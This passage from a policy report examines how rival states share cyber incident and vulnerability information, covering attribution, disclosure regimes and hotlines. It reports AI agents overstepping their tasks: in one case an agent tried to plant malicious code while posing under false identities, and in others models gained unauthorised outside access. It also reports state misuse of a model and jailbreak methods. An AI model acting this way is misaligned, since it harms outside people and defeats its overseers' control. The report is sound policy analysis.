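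Jiang (2026), a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, cites the episode in a policy brief on the risks of linking AI with cyber, space and nuclear systems. He also cites a US Cyber Command description of "defend forward", the American doctrine of acting in foreign networks to stop threats at their source. A Chinese official who has read about both will probably not assume that an unexplained American program in a Chinese network is there by accident.

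### Notices that accuse nobody

CNCERT's routine work with American teams on botnets shows that even rivals will answer a request that doesn't assign blame. Much of the Exchange clean-up didn't depend on attribution either. Server owners had to know that the flaw existed and how to look for intruders, but they didn't need to know whether the intruders worked for a ministry. In April 2021, with a court's permission, the FBI removed the hackers' access tools from hundreds of American servers, three months before the government formally blamed anyone.

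Governments can exchange useful information before they settle attribution. But asking another country's emergency team to clean up infected machines can sometimes achieve little, as the Volt Typhoon case shows. The hackers reached their targets through hundreds of outdated home and small-office routers in the United States. An American analyst who traced the traffic back would have found another American victim, with no machine in China for CNCERT, the Chinese emergency team, to clean. The FBI cleared those routers itself, in an operation it announced in January 2024.

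A neutrally worded message can also imply an accusation. If the suspicious address belongs to a military unit or a known government contractor, the recipient will understand what the sender suspects. If the recipient's CERT is part of an intelligence service, the request may reach the people running the operation.

Above all, cleaning a compromised machine doesn't reveal what the intruder wanted. Leaving attribution out of notices works well for containing an incident, and some proposals would bar attribution from an AI channel for that reason. It works less well for preventing mistaken retaliation, because a government considering a response needs some idea of who did it and why.

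### When nobody may have ordered the attack

An AI may also carry out an attack that nobody intended. AI models now work as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps and choose their own methods. A victim that finds an automated intrusion may have to consider three explanations, and its logs may look the same in each case.

| Explanation | Who chose to attack | Evidence that would help most | Who holds it |
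|---|---|---|---|
| A state used a model | Officials or their contractors | Orders, staff records, intercepted messages | The attacking state, and perhaps a foreign intelligence service |
| Criminals misused a model | The criminals | Account details, payments, instructions to the model | The company that runs the model, or only the criminals if they run it themselves |
| A model acted outside its instructions | Nobody | The instructions and a full record of the model's actions | Whoever was running the model |

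Anthropic reported the best-known case of the first kind. According to its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude, the company's AI model, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, spent ten days mapping it, banned the accounts and published its report in November.

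Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from searching a network to breaking into it. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The model's share of the work would not reduce the responsibility of a state that sponsored such an operation.

But the method makes attribution harder for the victims. The hackers relied mainly on freely available security-testing tools, so investigators had little custom code to match with earlier intrusions. The hackers had told the model that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic could see the accounts and the instructions, but a victim would have seen common tools working very fast, which almost anybody with an account could have been running.

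The report doesn't explain how Anthropic linked the accounts to the Chinese state. The company may have wanted to protect its detection methods, and governments give a similar reason. But readers have to trust the conclusion of an American company that competes with Chinese ones. According to press reports at the time, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said he was not familiar with the report and that China combats hacking. That reply was milder than China's response to the Exchange attribution, perhaps because no government had made the accusation.

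Anthropic says it notified the affected organisations and "relevant authorities", without naming them. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has said that American officials asked Beijing about the accounts before the report came out.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested how well models could solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs went beyond their task and took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used false identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

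The maintainers of that project could see strangers, apparently human, pushing for a harmful change. Two years earlier, someone using similar methods had put a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used piece of free software, and many researchers suspected a state was responsible. If the maintainers' government had investigated the 2026 attempt using only the evidence on their side, it might reasonably have suspected a state too. It would have been partly right, because a government body was running the agent, but wrong about that body's intention.

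AISI could explain what had happened because it had the instructions and the records. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the runs within an hour. AISI told GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, before publishing its account, and helped inform the users concerned. Because the notice came from the source, the victim did not have to attribute the incident. But AISI's job is to find such behaviour, and it was dealing with a company in a friendly country. A military laboratory that had caused the same incident in a rival's network would find it much harder to send such a notice.

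People may doubt even a prompt and honest notice. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators wondered whether the recent run of AI incidents was a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. A rival government would have more reason for suspicion, because a state that attacked deliberately could also claim that the model acted by itself.

The records may not fully dispel that suspicion. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes rerunning simulated versions of the test with Mythos 5, the Anthropic model behind most of the incidents. In these runs, the model's written reasoning frequently described the people it was targeting as simulated, on invalid grounds. Yet the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The operator's instructions can show that nobody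 ordered an attack, but the model's reasoning is weak evidence of why it happened. A foreign government would also have to trust that nobody had edited the records.

A sincere denial can also be false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic found three after searching about 141,000 records, but did not find the fourth, from January 2026, until August. If a foreign government had asked Washington in the spring whether an American model was behind the January intrusion, American officials could have checked with Anthropic and honestly said no.

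In most cyber disputes, the accused government is thought to know the truth and to be hiding it. In an AI incident, the accused government may have to investigate before it can answer. It may also be unclear which government should answer. In the British test, a UK institute was running American models on its own systems, and the target was on an American platform. A victim in another country could reasonably have complained to either the British or the American government.

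### Minutes to decide

In September 2026, US and Chinese experts warned that such uncertainty could quickly become dangerous. They said that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, leaders might have minutes to decide whether it was an attack by the other government (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*). The warning came from a dialogue that the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened since 2019.

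Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued in the institution's *Advancing human control of military AI* that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyber attacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. In the same publication, Jiang proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and red lines against autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems. In one of his scenarios, a country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened.

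The scenario gives leaders only minutes, but no known incident has forced them to decide that fast. The attributions in this section took far longer. Washington took four and a half months to attribute the Exchange hack, and even Anthropic, with direct access to the accounts, took ten days to map the espionage campaign. When Radicevic urged governments to talk early in a cyber incident, he meant the first few hours. If leaders had only minutes, they would have to decide without a reliable attribution, and a message from the other side might be the only new information they received.

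Jiang's hotline would let a government say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Saying that it is still under investigation is the most useful in the first minutes because it is likely to be true and requires no admission. But it gives the other side little reassurance, since an attacker could say the same to gain time. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the AI channel the US and Chinese governments have since agreed to has no means of verification.

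The red lines could also make the hotline harder to use. If both governments had promised that no AI system would attack nuclear command networks on its own, an official who reported such an attack would be admitting a broken promise. The promise might still be worth having, because it could lead armed forces to build safer systems. But the two governments would have to treat an accident that was reported promptly much more leniently than one that was concealed, or officials would have a reason to stay silent.

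The human chain of command may be too slow in any case. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom Baptista and Chen quote, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States until the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days. Leaders could approve a standard "we are investigating" message in advance for a duty officer to send at once, but the officer would still have to recognise that the incident was their own side's.

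## Why states withhold vulnerability information

A government may be willing to report an incident but refuse to describe the flaw behind it. Suppose engineers at an electricity company find that intruders entered through a zero-day in its remote-login software. The national CERT could warn other countries within hours. The most useful warning would name the software, describe the flaw, list the kinds of system still exposed and identify the log entry that revealed the intrusion.

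The details that help defenders also help attackers. A foreign CERT could use a description of a vulnerability to protect its own power companies, but a foreign intelligence service could use it to break into another country's. Attackers could also pick targets from a list of systems that need repair. A log entry can help other teams find an intrusion, but if the intruders obtain it, they learn what to hide next time. Labels that limit onward sharing don't solve this problem when the sender's main worry is the recipient's own government.

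The CERT could omit the details, but a warning about "intrusions through remote-access software" would give engineers abroad very little to act on. The sending state's intelligence agencies may also want to keep the flaw secret so they can exploit it later.

### How the United States decides

The US government weighs these interests through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" is the government's term for what each agency has at stake. The government created the process in 2010 and kept it secret until 2014. In April of that year, researchers revealed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used encryption library, and Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, denied the report and revealed the process to support its denial, according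 to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

The White House published a new charter for the process in November 2017. The Washington Times (2017) linked its release to growing concern about hoarded flaws and lost hacking tools. The main steps are:

1. An agency that finds a zero-day sends a description to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or withholding it.
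2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Those agencies have five business days to say how either choice would affect their work.
4. If they disagree, they try to reach a consensus. If that fails, a review board votes, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
5. If the board decides to disclose, the agency has seven business days to do so. If it decides to withhold, it reconsiders a year later, or within one business day of learning that somebody else is exploiting the flaw.

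The board's voting members include the CIA and the Defense Department, which use software flaws, and the Commerce, Treasury and Energy departments, which mostly worry about the companies and networks that depend on the software. Nobody from outside the government has a vote. The charter sets out four groups of criteria. The first covers defence, including how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and whether users would install a fix. The other three cover the flaw's value for intelligence and police work, the harm to relations with companies if the government's knowledge came out, and the harm to relations with other countries. The board can also choose an option between disclosing a flaw and withholding it, such as telling only selected organisations or limiting how agencies use it.

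Two kinds of flaws are exempt from the vote on disclosure. The first is flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement. Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called this exemption a problem because such agreements are reportedly very common, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*. The second is flaws that a foreign government shares under a memorandum of understanding. This exemption is easier to defend, since few allies would share a flaw if a board in Washington could vote to publish it. But it also means that allies can warn each other about a flaw without telling the product's maker.

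The first official count, ODNI's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, reports that the US government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new, and the government had considered the other ten in earlier years. ODNI could not say how many the makers had since fixed, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. The report also omits how many flaws the government withheld.

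The government had earlier claimed to disclose more than 90% of the flaws it reviewed. If that rate held for the new cases in 2023, agencies disclosed 29 and withheld about three. That year they also released ten flaws they had previously withheld, or about three years' worth at that rate. Agencies may have reviewed or withheld more flaws in the past, or the 90% may include flaws that were first withheld and later released. Neither the 90% nor the 2023 figures include flaws exempt from review.

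The case for keeping a flaw secret depends heavily on how soon somebody else will find it. A 2017 study by RAND, an American research institute, found that the more than 200 zero-days it examined typically lasted about seven years, and that outsiders discovered roughly 6% of them in a given year. Now that AI models can search code for flaws, outsiders will probably find them much sooner than these figures suggest. *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) argues that the US government's process for deciding whether to disclose flaws must change because AI will find so many more of them. Michael Daniel helped run that process as President Obama's cybersecurity adviser.

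### The flaw behind WannaCry

The NSA's best-known loss was a flaw in Windows file sharing, which the agency's EternalBlue tool used to take over a computer without its owner doing anything. *The Washington Post* reported in 2017, citing former officials, that the NSA used the tool for more than five years, and that some in the agency had discussed whether it was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft about the flaw. Daniel told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 the NSA was reviewing its flaws internally, without the wider discussion that the process required. If the newspaper's dates are right, the NSA probably made its first decision to withhold this flaw on its own.

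In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began advertising stolen NSA tools. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017. A month later the group published one of the tools, EternalBlue. On 12 May the WannaCry worm used it to spread to hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries, disrupting about a third of the health service trusts in England. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea. In June, NotPetya, a more destructive program that both governments attributed to the Russian military, also used EternalBlue.

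Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the NSA's loss of the exploit to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The comparison leaves out that Microsoft's customers had 59 days to install the fix before WannaCry. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which the fix was available from the start. Disclosure therefore protects only the people who install the fix, though the NSA could have given them years instead of weeks to do so by disclosing the flaw earlier.

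The NSA may have revealed the flaw to a rival by using it, before anyone stole the tool. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group, which others have linked to China's Ministry of State Security, was using a version of the NSA's tools by March 2016. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them from network traffic it observed during an NSA attack.

The warning that reached the world's hospitals in March 2017 was an ordinary Microsoft security bulletin that did not mention the NSA. A government notice explaining why this update was especially urgent might have persuaded more hospitals to install it, but it would have amounted to an admission. Henderson (2017) reports in *Post-WannaCry, White House Clarifies Approach to Vulnerability Disclosure* that the White House published the charter that November to make its decisions more transparent.

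### China's 48-hour rule

Chinese rules that took effect on 1 September 2021 require a company that learns of a security flaw in its own product to report it within 48 hours to a database run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Few flaws are fixed that quickly. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has fixed it, and they may not publish tools made for exploiting it. They also may not give unpublished details to any foreign organisation or person except the maker.

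The ministry said the rules would protect national cybersecurity, keep important networks running, and clarify who must report and fix a flaw. These are ordinary aims, since publishing a flaw early does expose users and some companies ignore reports until a regulator asks. Chinese commentators could also answer American criticism by pointing to the NSA, which had kept secret the flaw used in WannaCry. After that attack, *China Daily* wrote that the United States should take some of the blame.

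European law also requires fast reports to authorities. From September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives manufacturers 24 hours to send an early warning about flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The Chinese rule also covers flaws that nobody has used, which are the most valuable to an intelligence service.

In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares the reports with CNCERT, the national emergency team. CNCERT in turn shares vulnerability reports with partners that include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, as well as a university and a security company with past links to military hacking. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, had earlier found that a separate vulnerability database run by the security ministry was slow to publish some of the flaws that Chinese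 hackers were using. When the company looked again in 2018, somebody had changed the publication dates.

Microsoft went further in 2022, saying that an increase in zero-day attacks by China-based groups probably reflected the first full year of the rules. The timing fits, but the groups may have hired better researchers, or investigators may have become better at noticing zero-days. None of this evidence links a particular flaw in the ministry's database to an attack, but it does show that the security ministry can get the reports, which is enough to make a foreign company careful.

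### Log4j and SharePoint

The first well-known penalty after the rules took effect went to a company that had followed normal international practice. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately told the Apache Software Foundation about a flaw in Log4j, a free logging component that the foundation maintains and a vast number of programs use. The flaw became public about two weeks later, and attackers worldwide began to use it. In December, the industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud as a partner in its threat-sharing platform for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. According to Chinese press reports, the ministry had learned of it from someone else.

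Alibaba may not have broken the 48-hour rule. The rule binds the software's maker, in this case Apache, while others who find a flaw are only encouraged to report it. But Alibaba's own products used Log4j, so the ministry could regard it as a provider too. Alibaba said it had not realised at first how serious the flaw was. Whether or not it broke the rule, other Chinese companies could see that telling only the maker was risky.

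American officials thought the penalty confirmed their fears. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated the Log4j case in 2022, worried that China's rules would give its government time to exploit flaws before defenders could fix them.

Microsoft acted on a similar worry in 2025. Since 2008 it had given selected security companies early details of flaws so that their products could block attacks as soon as a fix came out. In July 2025, hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. The first attacks came about two weeks after Microsoft began briefing the security companies and a day before it released its initial fixes. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China, and China denied involvement in hacking.

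Bloomberg News reported that Microsoft was investigating a possible leak from the programme. In August the company confirmed that it had limited what it gave to firms in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China. Those firms would no longer receive sample attack code, only a written description at the same time as the fix. Microsoft has not publicly shown that a Chinese partner leaked the SharePoint flaws, and hackers may have found them independently. The limit makes sense even without proof of a leak, because a Chinese firm can't credibly promise to withhold information that its government may demand. However, it also delays protection for that firm's honest customers.

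### Telling the maker

In 2016, OSCE states accepted a modest commitment, CBM 16, to encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information on "available remedies", including with companies. When states exchange this information with each other, they should use protected channels, such as the contact network. They need not disclose flaws they have found themselves, so a government that keeps many zero-days can still comply fully by publishing a reporting policy and passing on news of fixes.

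Most flaws reach the people who can fix them by another route, coordinated disclosure. A finder privately tells the product's maker, who confirms the flaw and prepares a fix, and the two then publish at about the same time. Finders usually set a deadline so that the maker cannot ignore them. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, normally allows 90 days. If a finder cannot reach the maker or doesn't trust it, an intermediary can help. US guidance publicised by the NSA gives this role to national emergency teams and independent coordinators.

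A software maker is a better recipient than a foreign government. It can repair the product for every user and normally wants to, whereas a foreign CERT can at best protect its own country until a fix exists. The finder can describe the flaw to the maker without naming the electricity company that was attacked or explaining how its engineers noticed the intruders. When the fix comes out, rival states receive it at the same time, so neither has given the other a head start.

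Even intelligence agencies sometimes report flaws directly to the maker. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, reported a dangerous Windows flaw to Microsoft in 2019, and the NSA publicly took credit for reporting another in January 2020. The Chinese rules also allow researchers to tell a foreign maker about an unpublished flaw. American and Chinese researchers can therefore help secure the same product even if their governments share no vulnerability information with each other.

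The method can leave users who have not updated exposed, because attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to find out what the maker changed. It also requires a maker that is free to keep the secret, which the 48-hour rule prevents in China. Most importantly, it works only when there is something to fix.

### When the flaw is in an AI model

A government may want to warn another that criminals have persuaded an AI model to help them plan a dangerous attack. A useful warning would have to explain how they got past the model's safeguards, and that explanation may be a working jailbreak that others could copy. The warning would also confirm that the model can give such help. If thieves have instead copied the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make it work), a warning would reveal that the company's security had failed and perhaps how.

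AI companies can repair flaws faster than ordinary software makers when customers don't have to install the fix. In 2025 the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with misleading text on a website to take over the user's session. The product ran on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. Otherwise, coordinated disclosure worked much as it does for other software.

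A jailbreak is harder to fix than a conventional software flaw because the maker cannot just correct a faulty line of code. Training or filters may block one wording and leave a similar one working. The same method can also work on competitors' products. In 2023 Zou and colleagues found strings of text that defeated safeguards on openly available models and also worked, to varying degrees, on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes a newer jailbreak of a frontier model that took experts six hours to develop. It argues that existing reporting forms, severity scores and timetables were not designed for a single finding that may affect hundreds of millions of users.

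| Problem | Nearest thing to a patch | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of a model on the company's servers | New filters or further training | Variants of the method, and other companies' models |
| Jailbreak of a model that anyone can download | A safer new version | Every copy of the old version |
| Theft of a model's weights | Better security for the next model | The stolen copy, whose safeguards the thief can remove |
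| A dangerous capability | Limits on access, and stronger defences elsewhere | Other developers who may reach the same capability |

Where there is no patch, keeping the method secret may be the main protection, at least for a time. Governments therefore have a better reason to say little than they would with ordinary software, though less honest ones can also use it as an excuse.

### What testing institutes can share

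Government AI institutes may seem well suited to exchange such findings, as emergency teams do for intrusions. Sharing test methods can save them work, and a weakness that one institute finds may also exist in models that another is about to examine. The British and American institutes signed a memorandum in April 2024 to share information about models' capabilities and risks. Sharing is relatively easy for these two because both have close ties with the leading American developers and with each other's governments.

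The institutes depend on access that companies give voluntarily. A developer may let an institute test an unreleased model only if the results stay confidential. If the institute shared a jailbreak with a foreign counterpart and the jailbreak leaked, the developer might refuse the next test. The tests are also sensitive, because a detailed set of questions about weapons shows which steps its writers consider difficult, and a developer that obtained the questions could train its model to pass.

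*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers whether cooperation between rival states would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. It judges shared protocols and research on verifying agreements to be more suitable for cooperation than some other kinds of safety work. On that reasoning, institutes in Washington and Beijing could agree on how to describe the severity of a jailbreak long before they could share the jailbreak itself.

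Institutes can also publish findings about a rival's models to warn customers. In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were much easier to hijack than the American ones it tested, and the US Commerce Secretary used the results to argue against relying on foreign AI. The findings may well be right, but Chinese developers would still have reason to expect that if they shared details of their flaws with an American institute, it would use them the same way.

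### Early warning about capabilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) adapts coordinated disclosure from software to AI model capabilities. A "finder", such as a developer or an outside researcher, would report evidence of a dangerous capability to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defender" agencies, which would work in groups, each with a lead agency. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes public.

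In one of two examples, a developer discovers before release that its model is good at hacking. The government and the developer then use that ability to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure. In the other, someone improves a freely available biological design tool enough that it gives real help in designing pathogens. The tool is already public, but the government can track progress and gradually develop countermeasures.

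The proposal depends on a definition of dangerous capabilities that doesn't yet exist. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought current definitions too vague. Companies worried about liability might report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while others might report nothing because they fear the law wouldn't protect them. All seven recommendations are also for American public bodies, developers or organisations working with them, so a foreign government would learn of a capability only if the US government decided to share it.

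In 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Its Project Glasswing let selected organisations use the model first to find and fix flaws. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, a podcast with a guest who advises Anthropic, describes the project as an attempt at a private version of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that such limits work only temporarily, since Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months. At least one group had already gained unauthorised access to Mythos through a vendor.

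Three US government departments run Gold Eagle, a scheme to coordinate the fixing of flaws. The scheme relies on companies to share newly found vulnerabilities voluntarily, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026). Unlike the Chinese database, it can't penalise a company for not sharing them. But one of the three departments is Defense, which includes the NSA, and a Chinese company would be as reluctant to report its unfixed flaws to Gold Eagle as Microsoft is to send attack code to Chinese firms.

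### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

In the first week of December 2026, the public learned that Anthropic and OpenAI, while testing unreleased models, had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the companies' joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so there is no maker to fix them. They do not affect the new American post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to resist future quantum computers.

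The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. That day the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Eight large technology companies backed the advice.

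Britain had received a separate briefing. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of its National Cyber Security Centre, said the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms. The companies' statement mentions no foreign government, and there is no public sign that anyone briefed China.

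At least one other company, Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, knew something. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Matthew Prince, as writing that the company "were briefed on something" and could not yet give all the details. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) understands that the outside experts who know have promised secrecy and risk losing access if they speak. Everyone else lacked the names of the algorithms, the methods and the exact dates of discovery.

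Even this guarded warning gave outsiders clues about the weakness. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms singled out in the NSA's guidance that the secret might be an attack by ordinary computers on common 256-bit elliptic curves, which websites use to set up secure connections. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve was broken, which to cryptographers doesn't necessarily mean that anyone can use the attack in practice. Neither account is official, and both may be wrong. But a capable attacker could draw the same inference, and knowing that a weakness exists makes it much easier to look for.

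The vagueness also caused problems. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the threat, while cryptocurrency prices plunged. Soghoian feared that organisations would upgrade in a panic and break important systems. He also asked whether the NSA had already known of the weaknesses, a question nobody outside the government can answer. He doubted that the VEP covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

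The argument for secrecy is stronger for a cryptographic flaw than for a flaw in Windows, because no single company can send everybody a patch and each organisation has to replace its own cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and Britain's timetable allows until the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. The flaw may therefore have to stay secret for years, rather than the 90 days that Project Zero would allow.

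It may not last that long, because two companies made such discoveries separately within a few months, although they have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likens the agency's efforts to a secret regulatory regime. The companies' statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, secrecy helps only when organisations use the time to migrate.

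In effect, the US government published the remedy while telling very few about the flaw, much like the approach set out in CBM 16. Chinese banks and ministries can read the public advice, but China has begun to develop its own post-quantum standards, and its officials have little reason to trust the NSA on which mathematics is safe. Without details of the flaw, they cannot check whether their existing systems or planned replacements share it.

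## How political distrust closes channels

A Chinese official who doubts the NSA's advice on cryptography can ignore it. Disbelief is the mildest effect of distrust, since the recipient still gets the message and reads it. A recipient may also suspect that the sender is using the channel to gather intelligence, for example by describing part of an intrusion to learn how much the other side already knows. A government may also close a channel, or leave calls unanswered, to punish the other government for its actions elsewhere.

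These effects need different remedies, but they are hard to tell apart from outside because all of them can end in silence. Better technical evidence might persuade a recipient who doubts a message, but it won't reassure one who fears spying, and it won't help when a government is refusing calls because of a visit to Taiwan. The United States and Russia have had all three problems on lines they set up specifically for cyber incidents.

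### The three lines of 2013

The *Joint Statement by President Barack Obama and President Vladimir V. Putin* announced these lines on 17 June 2013, during a G8 summit in Northern Ireland. The table draws on a White House fact sheet issued that month, *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*.

| Line | American end | Russian end | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
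| Link between emergency teams | US-CERT, in the Department of Homeland Security | Its Russian counterpart | Continuing exchange of technical data on malware that appears to come from the other country |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | State Department | Ministry of Defence | Formal inquiries, at any hour, about incidents of national concern |
| White House–Kremlin voice line | The cybersecurity coordinator | A deputy secretary of the Security Council | Direct talks in a crisis that an incident has caused |

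The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers were the oldest part of the arrangement. On 15 September 1987, the American and Soviet foreign ministers signed the agreement to create them, and the centers began formal operations the following April, according to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*. Their main job is to pass on notices that arms control agreements require, such as a warning before a missile test. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, report that the staff also send messages about maintenance, and sometimes about matters unrelated to any treaty, and contact their counterparts every two hours to test the line. The OSCE checks its cyber contacts twice a year. The link between the centers carries emails and attachments, although journalists often call it a red phone.

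The presidents also set up a working group, and their officials had to agree on a name for its subject. Americans usually speak of cybersecurity, meaning the protection of systems and data, while Russians speak of international information security, which also covers what people publish online. The officials compromised on "threats to or in the use of" information technology. According to *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy* (2024), published by the Moscow think tank PIR Center, the Americans contributed "to" and the Russians "in the use of".

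The group first met in Washington in November 2013 and planned to meet in Russia the next year. That meeting never took place because the Obama administration froze the group's parent commission when the conflict over Ukraine began, but the lines stayed open.

### The messages of October 2016

In 2016 American intelligence agencies concluded that the Russian government had directed the theft of emails from the Democratic National Committee. Hackers were also scanning US state election systems. President Obama raised the matter with President Putin in person in September. On 7 October the administration publicly blamed Moscow, and the national security adviser, Susan Rice, gave the Russian ambassador a written warning from Obama to Putin. Rice told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the reply, which came about a week later, was "denial and obfuscation", and that its only notable feature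 was a reminder that Russia had nuclear weapons.

On 31 October, eight days before the election, the White House sent a message through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. It referred to the information published on 7 October and to the scanning of state election systems. According to a US official quoted by NBC Philadelphia, it said in part, "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace." The message thus combined an incident notice with a threat on a line that the two governments had set up for inquiries.

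Rice told the committee that she did not regard using the line as an escalation. Sending the message over the line addressed Russian officials' frequent objection that the Americans were not using official channels. The administration believed it had delivered the warning itself in September, when the presidents met.

The Senate Intelligence Committee knows of eight messages in the exchange, four from each side, only three of them substantive. The Americans followed their first message with more technical information. The Russians denied any connection with the activity and said some of it had affected Russia too.

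The two governments later described the exchange differently. The Americans described it as a warning, and an unnamed official called the Russian response "noncommittal", according to CyberScoop's *Washington believes they stopped Russian hackers with a press release*. Russian officials described it as a request for help that they had met in full. Oleg Khramov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, called the first message "vaguely-worded" and said it repeated press reports. He said a second message, in early 2017, listed internet addresses, and that Russia gave "exhaustive answers" but Washington never followed up (The Moscow Times' *Russia Reveals U.S. Appeals for Help in Election Hacking Investigation* (2017)).

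The two descriptions of the answer are compatible, because a reply can cover each address on a list and still avoid the question of who gave the orders. If Khramov's dates are right, no Russian answer to the detailed American data could have helped protect the vote, since the data arrived after it.

The Moscow Times' *Russia Is Ready to Publish Correspondence on Alleged U.S. Election 'Interference'* (2018) reports that a Russian official offered in December 2018 to publish the correspondence if Washington agreed. Neither government appears to have published the full exchange. Earlier that year, Russian Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova argued that the Americans were refusing direct talks because they had no evidence they could show specialists "without shame", according to Interfax's *Washington refuses from direct dialogue on cyber issues*.

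The warning may have had little effect. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in November 2016 that Russia seemed to have reduced its activity, but he dated the change from the public accusation on 7 October, more than three weeks before the White House used the line. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, doubted that anything had deterred the Russians, because they had mostly finished hacking. WikiLeaks was still publishing emails stolen from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman in the days before the vote, which required no further hacking.

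As a piece of equipment, the line worked. The message arrived and Moscow answered it, but neither side believed what the other wrote.

### Sending evidence to a security service

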